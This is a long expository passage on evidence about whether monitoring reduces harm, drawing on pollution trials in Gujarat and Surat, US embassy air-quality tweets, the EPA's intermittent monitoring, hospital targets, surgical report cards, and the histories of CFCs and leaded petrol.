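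The regulator ordered 373 plants in Surat to install monitors, and the researchers randomised the order in which most of them had to comply. They compared 141 early plants with 139 late ones. By the end, 97 per cent of the early plants were sending data and none of the late ones were. From March 2018 the regulator used the readings to identify the worst performers each week and send them text messages. It later added letters, meetings and, after four bad weeks in a row, an inspection. But it could not use the readings to punish a plant, because the law required a sample that an inspector had taken by hand.

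The early plants ended up with particulate concentrations about 20 milligrams per cubic metre lower than the late plants, against an average of 185. The margin of error was 56 either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Surveyors who rated the darkness of the smoke from outside found no difference between the two groups.

Average concentrations across both groups fell from 338 to 185 during the study. A before-and-after comparison of the early plants alone could have made the monitors look very effective, but the late plants improved about as much without sending the regulator any data.

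The trial is weaker evidence for "no effect" than it first appears. About 40 per cent of the late plants had also installed monitors but not connected them, and having a monitor may have changed their behaviour. The estimate for average concentrations is also compatible with a reduction of up to 40 per cent. An analysis of proportional changes, which gives less weight to a few very dirty plants, is more informative. Its result is hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about 15 per cent.

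Greenstone, Pande and colleagues found a similar result in a second analysis of the same rollout, reported in the online appendix to *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*. They used the regulator's manual samples from 197 plants. The estimated effect of a monitor was 0.4 milligrams per cubic metre, with a standard error of 24 and an average of 143. They conclude that monitoring alone did not change emissions. A safer conclusion is that any effect was too small for either analysis to detect.

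### Putting a price on the readings

The third trial changed the consequences of monitor readings. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, studied 318 large plants in and around Surat, all of which the regulator had ordered to install monitors. A lottery put 162 plants into a new market for particulate emissions and left 156 under the old rules, where monitor readings still could not trigger a penalty. Since both groups had to have monitors, the difference between them measures the effect of the new incentives.

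In the market, a plant needed a permit for every kilogram it emitted. The regulator gave away 80 per cent of the permits and sold the rest. Plants that cut their emissions could sell spare permits to plants that found cutting expensive. Permits usually sold for between 5 and 16 rupees. At the end of each period of about a month, a plant with too few permits lost 200 rupees per missing permit from a deposit it had already paid.

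The regulator enforced the rule immediately. Two plants held too few permits in the first period, and one of them refused to post the required deposit. The regulator closed that plant for two weeks, and the plant paid more than ten times what the permits would have cost. Over the whole trial, plants held enough permits in 99 per cent of cases. Before the market began, only 66 per cent of the same group had met the old standard.

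Greenstone and colleagues report that plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others. Their estimates are in logarithms, and the exact conversion is 18 to 27 per cent, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. These gaps are the main weakness of the result, because plants outside the market sent data less reliably. To test how much the gaps could matter, Greenstone and colleagues assumed that when monitors sent no data, plants outside the market emitted their usual amount, while plants in the market emitted as much as on their dirtiest days (the 90th percentile of their own readings). The difference then shrank to about 10 per cent and might be due to chance. But plants in the market had a good reason to keep their monitors on, since the rules assumed high emissions for any long gap.

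The trial cannot show which incentive led plants to cut their emissions, because the market combined tradable permits, automatic fines and a limit on total emissions that turned out to be stricter than the old rules. Plants under the old rules might also have cut their emissions if the regulator had fined them automatically for breaking the existing standard.

Every plant already owned some pollution-control equipment, and the market did not lead plants to invest noticeably more in it. They probably ran the equipment for longer or maintained it better. Many plants had therefore not been making full use of a remedy they already had. The incentive might have achieved much less if engineers had still needed to invent one.

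The market also gave the regulator information. When it opened, the regulator capped emissions at 280 tonnes a month, a guess based on incomplete data. The monitors soon showed that this was too generous, and low permit prices showed that cleaning up was cheap. Plants revealed their costs whenever they bid for a permit, though they had little reason to reveal them to an inspector. Within a few months the regulator had lowered the cap to 170 tonnes.

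None of this would have been possible without the monitors. Chile once ran a market in particulate emissions but had no good way to measure them, so it regulated boiler capacity instead. Plants got no credit for running a filter or switching to a cleaner fuel, and the market eventually ended.

| Trial | What the regulator could see | What a plant stood to lose | Effect on pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
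| Gujarat audits | Mostly true readings instead of many false ones | Existing penalties, usually severe only for the dirtiest plants | Down 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water |
| Monitor rollout | Continuous readings from the early plants | Nothing on the monitor's evidence alone | None detected |
| Surat market | Continuous readings from both groups | The price of a permit for every kilogram, and automatic fines | Down 18 to 27 per cent |

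Each trial assigned its two groups by lottery, so comparisons between rows are less secure than comparisons within a row. For example, the audits mainly reduced water pollution, while the monitors recorded only air pollution, so part of the contrast between the first two trials may come from the difference in pollutants. The contrast between the second and third trials is more convincing because they took place in the same city, with the same pollutant and instruments.

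### Complaints that other people can see

Regulators also need a reason to act. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested this in China by randomly assigning firms that broke pollution standards to receive citizens' complaints either publicly on social media or privately. The regulator could learn of a violation from either kind of complaint, but a public one also let everyone else see whether the regulator responded.

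Public complaints reduced violations by 60 per cent and sulphur dioxide concentrations by 12 per cent, according to the summary of the trial in *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025). Private complaints had much smaller effects. When a public complaint had more likes and shares, regulators were 40 per cent more likely to reply in writing and 65 per cent more likely to investigate on site, according to SCCEI's *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a Stanford University research brief.

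The likes made inaction riskier for officials without adding any information about the pollution. Buntaine and colleagues think public complaints shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest. If so, the complaints worked because Chinese officials fear unrest, and complaints might have less effect where officials can safely ignore them.

Such campaigns might lead officials to focus on the firms in the news and neglect the rest. To test this, the researchers varied the design so that a larger share of firms received complaints in some prefectures than in others. They found no sign that firms without complaints polluted more as a result.

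Violations fell by 60 per cent, but sulphur dioxide concentrations fell only a fifth as much. A firm slightly above a legal limit can end its violation by cutting pollution a little. In Gujarat, pollution fell but compliance hardly changed, because the worst plants made large reductions and were often still above the limit. Counting only violations would therefore overstate the effect of the Chinese complaints and miss most of the effect of the Gujarat audits.

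### Games with known and unknown thresholds

Countries facing a shared danger have no regulator above them. They have to pay for prevention themselves, and each would prefer the others to pay. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used laboratory games to test whether better measurement helps in this situation. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), volunteers in groups of ten could each contribute money towards avoiding a catastrophe. If the group's contributions fell short of the threshold needed to avoid it, every member lost a large part of their earnings. Players could pledge contributions first, but the pledges were not binding.

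A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the payoffs work. Ten players can each pay up to €20 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €100, the catastrophe does not happen. If it falls short, every player loses another €20.

Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is €100, and nine players have each paid €10. The tenth can pay €10 and be safe, or pay nothing and lose €20. Paying is better, so once the group has settled on equal shares, nobody gains by withholding theirs. But if nobody else pays, one player's €20 cannot reach the threshold, so that player does better to keep it. In this coordination game, each player wants to pay if the others will, so the group's main problem is trust, and pledges can help with that.

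The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the players know only that the threshold is somewhere between €50 and €150, with every value equally likely. If they each paid €15, they would all be safe, and each would be €5 better off than if they all paid nothing. But one more euro reduces the risk of catastrophe by at most one percentage point, which is worth at most 20 cents to the player who pays it. Each player therefore does better by paying nothing, whatever the others do.

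Uncertainty about the size of the loss is much less damaging. If the threshold is €100 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €30, the average loss is still €20, so a player who cares only about the average faces the same choice as before.

The volunteers behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the catastrophe, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

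Barrett and Dannenberg's second experiment, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), varied the width of the range. In the simplified game, the value of an extra euro changes like this once the fund has reached the bottom of the range:

| Possible thresholds | Reduction in risk per extra euro | Worth to the player who pays | Worth to the whole group |
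|---|---|---|---|
| €50 to €150 | 1 percentage point | €0.20 | €2 |
| €75 to €125 | 2 points | €0.40 | €4 |
| €90 to €110 | 5 points | €1 | €10 |
| €95 to €105 | 10 points | €2 | €20 |

The extra euro always benefits the group, but it is worth more than a euro to the person paying only if the range is narrower than €20. If scientists narrowed the range from €100 to €50, they would halve the uncertainty without giving anybody a reason to pay. The second experiment found a dividing line of this kind. Groups almost always paid too little and suffered the catastrophe when the range was wide, but often avoided it when the range was narrow. They didn't always succeed, even with a narrow range, because players still had to trust each other.

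In Surat, measurement had no detectable effect without a separate incentive, but in the games a sufficiently precise measurement creates the incentive itself, because each player can see that their own contribution will decide the outcome. This depends on the harm having a sharp threshold. If the damage rose with every euro missing from the fund, knowing the exact amount would not stop anyone from relying on others to contribute.

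The problem is also easier in the laboratory than it would be for governments. The players risk modest sums, and they all believe what the experimenter tells them about where the threshold might be. Climate change may have real thresholds, but governments would have to agree on estimates of where they are before they could coordinate around them.

### Harms that were already on the list

All these experiments are about reducing a known problem, and none of the field trials solved one. Particulate pollution in Surat was 10 to 20 times the World Health Organization's standard before the market opened, and industry produced only about a third of it. If every industrial source in the area had cut its emissions by a quarter, the city's air would have improved by about 8 per cent. The trials were also too short to show whether plants would find ways around the new rules or auditors would start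 colluding with the people who checked them. The audit reform lasted two years and the market about one.

The trials are even less informative about unknown unknowns. Auditors in Gujarat tested for a fixed set of pollutants, including sulphur dioxide, particulates and ammonia. If a plant had replaced one of these with a harmful substance that nobody was testing for, the researchers would have recorded an improvement. They also did not test whether rewards for cleaning up listed pollutants drew effort away from finding unlisted ones, which is possible under the multitask model. In the threshold games, even the worst-informed players knew that a catastrophe was possible, what it might cost them and how to prevent it.

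## Natural experiments: what happens when monitoring starts, stops or pauses

The trials in Gujarat each covered a few hundred factories for about two years at most. Natural experiments can cover whole countries for decades, but researchers have to show that whatever changed the monitoring, such as a budget cut or a fixed calendar, was unrelated to the harm.

Air pollution suits such studies because researchers can estimate it from satellite data whether or not anyone is measuring it on the ground. The satellites record how particles in the air scatter and absorb sunlight.

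### Embassies that published their readings

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly readings of fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. Its staff had worried about their health and could not find official Chinese figures. Other embassies soon wanted monitors too. *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits* (Jha and La Nauze, 2022) used the spread of the monitors to test whether publishing readings makes the air cleaner.

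Jha and La Nauze followed 466 cities in 136 countries from 1998 to 2019. Fifty of the cities had embassy monitors by 2020. Because the monitors arrived in different years, the researchers could compare the change in a city's air quality after its monitor arrived with the change over the same years in cities without one. A worldwide trend towards cleaner air would affect both groups, so it could not explain a difference between them.

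The monitors reduced fine particles by an estimated 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. KALW (2025), a San Francisco public radio station, reported an average fall of 10 per cent. Hasan and Myllyvirta, in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*, report that this prevented an estimated 303 early deaths in the median city in 2019 if only people within 10 kilometres of the embassy benefited, and 895 if the whole city did.

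A second piece of evidence is the extra pay the State Department gives its staff for living in difficult conditions, including dirty air. These payments fell after monitoring began, although the monitors might have pushed them up by documenting how bad the air was. The drop saved the median embassy about $34,000 a year, while a monitor cost less than $10,000 a year.

Embassy air monitors had an effect even though embassies cannot fine foreign factories. In Surat, monitors made no detectable difference when the regulator could not use their readings to punish anyone. The embassies, however, published their readings. In November 2010 the Beijing account described the air as "Crazy Bad", a label its programmers had written as a joke, never expecting to need it. Residents demanded action, and the Chinese government later issued a national air quality plan and expanded its own monitoring network.

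La Nauze told Stanford Social Innovation Review that several mechanisms could be at work, including campaigning by residents, implicit pressure from the US government and people changing their own behaviour. Residents may also have trusted the embassy more because it had no reason to manipulate the figures. *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs for local VS US* (2021) describes an analysis in which Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann found statistically significant differences between readings from local government and US stations. These differences do not prove that anyone falsified data, because stations in different parts of a city record different air.

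The main weakness of the embassy study is that the monitors were not randomly assigned. Embassies probably wanted them most where people had begun to worry about the air, and local residents may have begun pressing for action at about the same time. Comparing cities controls for worldwide trends and permanent differences between cities, but not for a local change in concern about the air that coincided with the monitor's arrival.

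### What happened when publication stopped

On March 4, 2025, the State Department stopped publishing the embassies' readings, citing budget constraints, according to AFP's *US embassies end pollution data popular in China and India* (2025). A budget decision in Washington is unlikely to depend on the smog in Accra or Kinshasa, so in this respect the end of publication is a better natural experiment than its start. Hasan and Myllyvirta note that the department also told embassies to keep their monitors running, so measurement continued in principle, but the public could no longer see the results.

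NPR's *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (2026) describes a study suggesting that local pollution rose by 24 to 33 per cent after the monitoring stopped. This supports the idea that publicity had been holding pollution down, but the rise is surprisingly large. If a monitor had reduced a city's pollution from 100 units to 90, a rise of 24 per cent would take it to about 112, which is higher than before monitoring began.

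Part of the explanation could be that 10 per cent was an average, and the monitors' effect grew over time. But the effect of ending publication is harder to isolate than the effect of starting it, because the embassies all stopped on the same day. The estimate could include the effects of anything else that changed in those cities that spring, when the US government was cutting other overseas and environmental spending. The study also had at most 18 months of data, so the direction of its result is more trustworthy than the size.

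The loss of the feed also made cheaper sensors less reliable, because researchers had used the embassy monitors to calibrate them. The journalist Rebecca Root reports that a group in the Democratic Republic of Congo could no longer do this. Hasan and Myllyvirta count six countries that lost all their air quality monitoring, while Root counts 17 where the embassies had supplied the only public data. Achanta and Aung (2025) report in *Air quality indicators* that a journal withdrew its acceptance of their paper on air pollution in Indian cities because readers could no longer get the raw data.

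Satellites may fill some of the gap. *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* describes a University of Chicago pilot that sent daily pollution alerts to influential social media users in five cities. The alerts got about 70,000 views in the first month, but the team has not yet measured any effect on air quality. It hopes to assign alerts at random, which could let it test the effect of publicity without the doubts that arise from which cities got monitors and when.

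The 35-day US government shutdown of 2018–19 also kept inspectors away. Penn State (2026) reported that coal-fired power plants increased their daily particle emissions during the shutdown. Because the shutdown was not a response to the plants' emissions, cause is easier to establish than in a comparison of strict and lax regulators. However, the shutdown interrupted environmental enforcement as a whole, so we cannot use it to separate the effect of monitoring from that of punishment.

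### Cleaner air one day in six

Under the US Clean Air Act, a county that exceeds the limits on particles in outdoor air faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. For years, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many monitoring sites take readings only one day in six. A site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule, compared with $41,000 for daily readings. The EPA published the schedule in advance, so anybody could find out when the monitors would be off.

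Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. The six-day monitoring schedule is almost as good as random assignment. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, and because a week has seven days, monitoring falls equally often on each day of the week. If nobody reacted to the schedule, pollution should be the same on monitored and unmonitored days.

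The satellites recorded 1.6 per cent less particulate pollution on monitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution varied little across the other five days. Zou found no such pattern around sites that took readings every day. At 490 sites that eventually closed, the gap was about 2.1 per cent while they were operating. It disappeared after they closed, because pollution rose on the days when they would have taken readings and hardly changed on the rest. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitored days without increasing them on the others to compensate.

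More than 800 other sites measured hazardous air pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar, but the law set no standard for their results. Zou found no gap around these sites, which fits the evidence from Surat that measurement without consequences has little effect. However, the satellites track particles and would not detect a change in many hazardous gases.

Pollution did fall on monitored days, but readings from those days alone made the fall in average pollution look six times as large as it was. If pollution is 100 units on five days and 98.4 on the sixth, a monitor that runs only on the sixth day records a fall of 1.6 per cent, while average pollution over all six days has fallen by less than 0.3 per cent. Zou found a gap of more than 7 per cent between monitored and unmonitored days when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the legal limit for the yearly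 average, and almost no gap when its air had recently been clean. By the same arithmetic, a 7 per cent gap means an average fall of about 1.2 per cent.

Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. Factories can't usually see the previous month's readings easily, but local agencies can. The agencies also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy on bad days. Zou studied 6,232 of these warnings and found that agencies were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day, so people with asthma were less likely to be warned when the monitor was off. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which usually have spare capacity and can shift production between days more easily than power stations can.

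The comparison measures only the difference between monitored and unmonitored days. If fear of federal penalties had made the air 20 per cent cleaner on all six days, the gap would be the same. Zou's result is therefore evidence that some of the recorded improvement was staged for monitored days, but it does not mean that the Clean Air Act failed.

### Monitors that went offline

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) made a similar comparison for 2014 to 2020. It estimated that fine particle pollution was about 4 per cent higher when daily monitors were offline, and about 9 per cent higher when monitors scheduled to run every third day were offline. The result for monitors scheduled for every sixth day was inconclusive.

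These estimates are larger than Zou's but less reliable. Zou classified days by a fixed calendar, while the inspectors used records of when monitors were offline, which would include breakdowns and maintenance. The inspectors also pooled sites without adjusting for season, weather or location. If monitors in dirtier places go offline more often, offline days will look dirtier even if nobody reacts to the schedule. For earlier years, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 per cent at sites on the one-in-three schedule, too small to distinguish from chance.

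The inspectors' second analysis is more convincing because it compared each site only with itself. Among 423 sites that operated intermittently, 151 had significantly dirtier air when they were offline and 17 had significantly cleaner air. The daily sites showed no such imbalance, with 22 dirtier and 24 cleaner. This fits Zou's finding that predictable gaps in monitoring encourage people to exploit them, and casts doubt on the 4 per cent estimate for daily sites.

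Missing this pollution could have serious consequences near the legal limit. Of the 173 sites where the air was dirtier when monitors were offline, 31 would have indicated a breach of the current standard if the inspectors had counted that pollution. The EPA said its own analyses, which it did not share with the inspectors, did not support the findings, but it accepted their recommendations. It had already stopped publishing the intermittent schedule in December 2024, and it promised to build a screening tool that compares monitor readings with other pollution data.

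In 2017, Texas gave a company readings from a nearby monitor at five-minute intervals. A news organisation alleged that the company used them to adjust its emissions and keep the monitor's readings down. Oklahoma had given the same company's plant there similar access, but withdrew it after a complaint. Hiding the monitoring schedule would not have helped in the Texas case. Continuous monitoring leaves no day unmonitored, but a polluter who sees the results immediately can learn how to avoid detection by a particular monitor.

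### Waiting times in English hospitals

Air monitors mostly miss pollution at other times and places. A hospital target can also lead staff to neglect patients it doesn't cover. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) studied the "targets and terror" system introduced in England in the early 2000s. The government published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust, based largely on a few targets, and managers of poorly rated trusts could lose their jobs. One target was that patients should spend no more than four hours in an emergency department.

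In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 the figure was 5.3 per cent, although more people were using emergency services. Waits for planned operations also fell. Health spending was rising quickly at the time, so a comparison with earlier years cannot show that the targets were responsible. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, whose health service did not adopt the same system of public ratings and sackings. It found that long waits for planned operations fell more in England, so at least part of the improvement probably came from the targets.

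Some of the reported improvement was false. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and some services recorded far fewer responses just over eight minutes than just under. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside because the four-hour clock started only when they came inside.

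In an example of the multitask problem, the Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its figures were accurate, but at least 25 patients lost some of their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays. The hospital's managers could have learned about the harm from its own clinical incident reports, but the harm did not affect their rating.

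### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, so that patients could choose better hospitals and surgeons. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992.

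Surgeons can lower their surgical death rate by operating better, but also by refusing the patients most likely to die. Suppose 1,000 people need a bypass, of whom 800 are fairly healthy and 200 are very ill. With surgery, 2 per cent of the healthier patients and 10 per cent of the very ill would die. Without surgery, 15 per cent of the very ill would die.

| | Surgeons accept everyone | Surgeons refuse the very ill |
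|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 800 |
| Deaths after surgery | 36 | 16 |
| Published death rate | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Deaths among all 1,000 patients | 36 | 46 |

The published rate falls by 44 per cent even though ten more people die. The states adjusted their figures for patients' known risks to prevent this, but a surgeon who examines a patient may notice risks that the adjustment leaves out.

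*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided the problem by following all elderly patients who had heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery, so surgeons' choices about whom to operate on did not affect who was studied. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that did not publish report cards, using records from 1987 to 1994.

They found that surgeons shifted towards healthier patients. Hospitals also spent more, and heart attack patients had worse outcomes overall, especially those who were already very ill. One benefit was that the sickest patients became more likely to have surgery at teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. The researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data cover only the first few years, so they cannot rule out that results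 improved once patients, surgeons and statisticians had more experience with the reports.

Publicity may have worked better for the embassies partly because a city cannot avoid its dirtiest air the way surgeons could avoid their riskiest patients. An embassy's neighbours could still move pollution to another district, but the satellite estimates covered the surrounding area as well as the air at the monitor.

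### Harms without an instrument

In most of these cases, people reduced the measured harm but also made it look smaller than it was. Researchers and inspectors could distinguish real reductions from false ones because they had another source of information, such as satellite data or the records of patients who never had surgery. The honest audits in Gujarat exposed false reports in the same way. The second source can be a very different instrument, but somebody has to know which harm to look for.

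Like the Gujarat trials, these studies cannot include an unknown unknown, because each began with a danger somebody had thought worth measuring. Even in Bristol, doctors knew about the kind of harm the patients suffered and that follow-up appointments prevented it.

Broad measures such as total deaths are a partial exception, because they include deaths from causes nobody has identified. But they are not very sensitive. In a city with 10,000 deaths a year, chance alone typically moves the total by about 100 in either direction, so a new danger that killed 100 people a year could easily go unnoticed. A larger rise might prompt doctors to look for a cause, but only after people had begun to die.

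Even the estimate that the embassy monitors prevented 303 deaths in the median city depended on earlier discoveries. Jha and La Nauze measured a fall in fine particles and calculated how many deaths it would prevent, rather than counting deaths directly. They could do this only because other researchers had already found that fine particles kill people.

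## Case histories of hazards that were measured

Few trials or natural experiments last long enough to show people solving a problem. A case history can follow a single hazard from first use to remedy, but it has no comparison group. The five hazards below are also famous, some because people dealt with them, so they can't be used to estimate how often people solve the problems they measure. They are more useful for comparing what happened after people measured each hazard.

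### CFCs and the ozone layer

Household refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, all of which are toxic. General Motors asked the engineer Thomas Midgley to find a safe replacement. According to Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?*, he presented the first chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, three days later. When the company announced it in 1930, Midgley inhaled some to show that it was harmless.

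CFCs were an unknown unknown when scientists began measuring them in the air, because nobody yet thought they were dangerous. The British chemist James Lovelock found CFC-11 all the way across the Atlantic, and wrote in 1973 that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart. The chlorine they released would destroy ozone, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer.

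The US government acted on the prediction alone. As Time magazine later reported, the government banned CFCs in spray cans, where manufacturers could easily switch to gases such as butane. Other countries kept using CFCs, and world production kept growing.

In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018) describe the ozone loss that they and their colleagues at NASA were looking for. Models predicted that total ozone overhead would fall by only about 1 per cent a decade, a decline that natural variation would hide for ten years or more. The scientists expected the clearest early loss to appear about 40 kilometres up.

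The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at its Halley station since the 1950s. By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley was about two thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, an account by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Jonathan Shanklin, who worked on the data, at first thought the loss was confined to Antarctica and only of scientific interest. He, Joe Farman and Brian Gardiner published the finding in May 1985.

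NASA's satellite software kept ozone readings far below its expected range but flagged them as unreliable. Textbooks often say, wrongly, that the satellite had seen the hole for years but the software threw the low readings away. The software estimated ozone by comparing each reading with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units (100 units is a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick). Processing ran about nine months late, so NASA did not see the readings from October 1983 until June 1984. Bhartia and McPeters say that the team then noticed the flagged readings within hours.

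The team sensibly checked the satellite against the trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's figure. But the station's figure was wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, as Gavin Schmidt explains in *What did NASA know?* (2017). NASA had to wait for the next spring's readings to confirm the loss, and it submitted a summary to a conference in December 1984, five months before the British paper appeared.

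Halley's readings would have settled the matter, but the British did not send them to the world ozone data centre. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values. His letter went to a balloon launch site, and there is no record that anyone there told the satellite team. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi also reported low ozone at a conference in 1984, but few people paid attention.

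Farman was less forgiving than Schmidt. In an interview that a reader quoted under Schmidt's article, he complained that agencies would spend millions of dollars on a satellite but not pay one person to look at the data it sent back. Three groups had measured the hole before most atmospheric scientists knew it existed. Schmidt thinks one of the other two would soon have reported it if Farman's team had not.

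Bhartia and McPeters call the ozone hole a Black Swan, which fits its location, season and size, since all three surprised the experts. But the basic danger, that CFCs would destroy ozone, had been public for eleven years. People had thought of the harm but badly underestimated it, so the hole was not an unknown unknown, although a historian who classified dangers more finely might count it as one.

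### What DuPont stood to gain

Everyone would benefit from a ban on CFCs, while the cost of replacing them would fall first on a small number of chemical companies, of which DuPont was the largest. In its position statement, DuPont (1986) said that neither the market nor regulation had given it a reason to commercialise substitutes, and that it could introduce them in volume in about five years if either did.

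DuPont kept resisting deep cuts even after the 1987 treaty. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, quotes a letter of March 4, 1988, in which the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions. An international panel of scientists then reported that ozone was also thinning over the Northern Hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived. Three weeks after Heckert's letter, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*.

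The timing suggests that a measurement changed the company's mind, but *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts more weight on profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers new, more profitable markets. The two explanations are compatible, because the new findings made a ban more likely, and a company that expects a ban would rather sell the replacement than defend the old product. The switch was still risky. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that key substitutes were at least five years away and that foreign competitors were also working on them.

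### The Montreal Protocol and the missing CFC-11

According to Time magazine, the first version of the Montreal Protocol was expected to cut world CFC production by a net 35 per cent by 1999. Falkner (2005) calls the agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution. In the years that followed, governments turned it into a full phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

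The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold games, argued in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that, because of these restrictions, a country lost more by staying out than by joining once most of its trading partners had joined.

Measurement mattered again after the ban. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2010, but in 2018 American scientists found that emissions had been rising since about 2012. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* puts the increase at about 13,000 tonnes a year. Ten years of such production would have delayed the end of the ozone hole by a few years. Continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed it by well over a decade. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern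 China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen sharply.

The stations could find the source because they happened to be downwind of it, but much of the world has no station nearby. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warning that even the existing ground network is getting smaller. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members meeting in November 2026 agreed on a $695 million fund for 2027 to 2029 but not on how to run new stations in poorly covered regions. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas covered by the treaty, because the amount in the atmosphere does not match what countries report. As with the factory audits in Gujarat, these reports need to be checked against independent measurements.

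A second gap was the treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that about 3.6 per cent leaks and that the use is growing. If nothing changes, the leaks will delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

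Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, but levels in the air fall much more slowly because CFCs last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* says that their levels over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to what they were before the hole appeared. It gives 2066 as the expected date of ozone recovery there, 2045 for the Arctic and 2040 for the rest of the world. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* notes that, for one standard measure of ozone-destroying chemicals, the projected return to 1980 levels slipped from 2049 to 2066 between the 2006 and 2022 assessments.

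The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributed to unusual weather. The 2026 hole covered an average of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. A NASA scientist estimated that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000.

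CFC production meets the standard for a solved problem. The ozone hole meets it when compared with the damage that scientists expected from unchecked production, but not when compared with its own peak.

### Leaded petrol

Midgley also developed leaded petrol, after finding in 1921 that a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, stopped car engines from knocking. A scientist at the US Public Health Service warned in 1922 that it might poison the public. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and in 1924 five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a refinery in New Jersey. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the public would be poisoned too, but so slowly that hardly anyone would notice before leaded petrol was in use everywhere.

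Sales of leaded petrol stopped in 1925 while a government committee of experts compared men who worked around it with men who did not. After some months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might appear only after longer exposure and asked for the research to continue. The government left that research to the industry. Nielsen thinks critics of inventions like leaded petrol had little influence because the benefits seemed large and the harms were easy to contest.

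For about four decades, most of the evidence on lead came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory was funded by the lead and car companies. He carefully measured lead in thousands of people and found it in all of them, including those who never handled it. He concluded that the body takes in lead naturally and copes with it below a certain level.

His comparison group was a poor baseline because its members had also been exposed to far more lead than is natural. Suppose that natural exposure puts 1 unit of lead in a person's blood, everyday exposure in a country full of lead adds 99, and working with petrol adds another 10. Comparing garage workers with office workers would show a small difference, 110 units against 100, but not that both groups had about a hundred times the natural amount.

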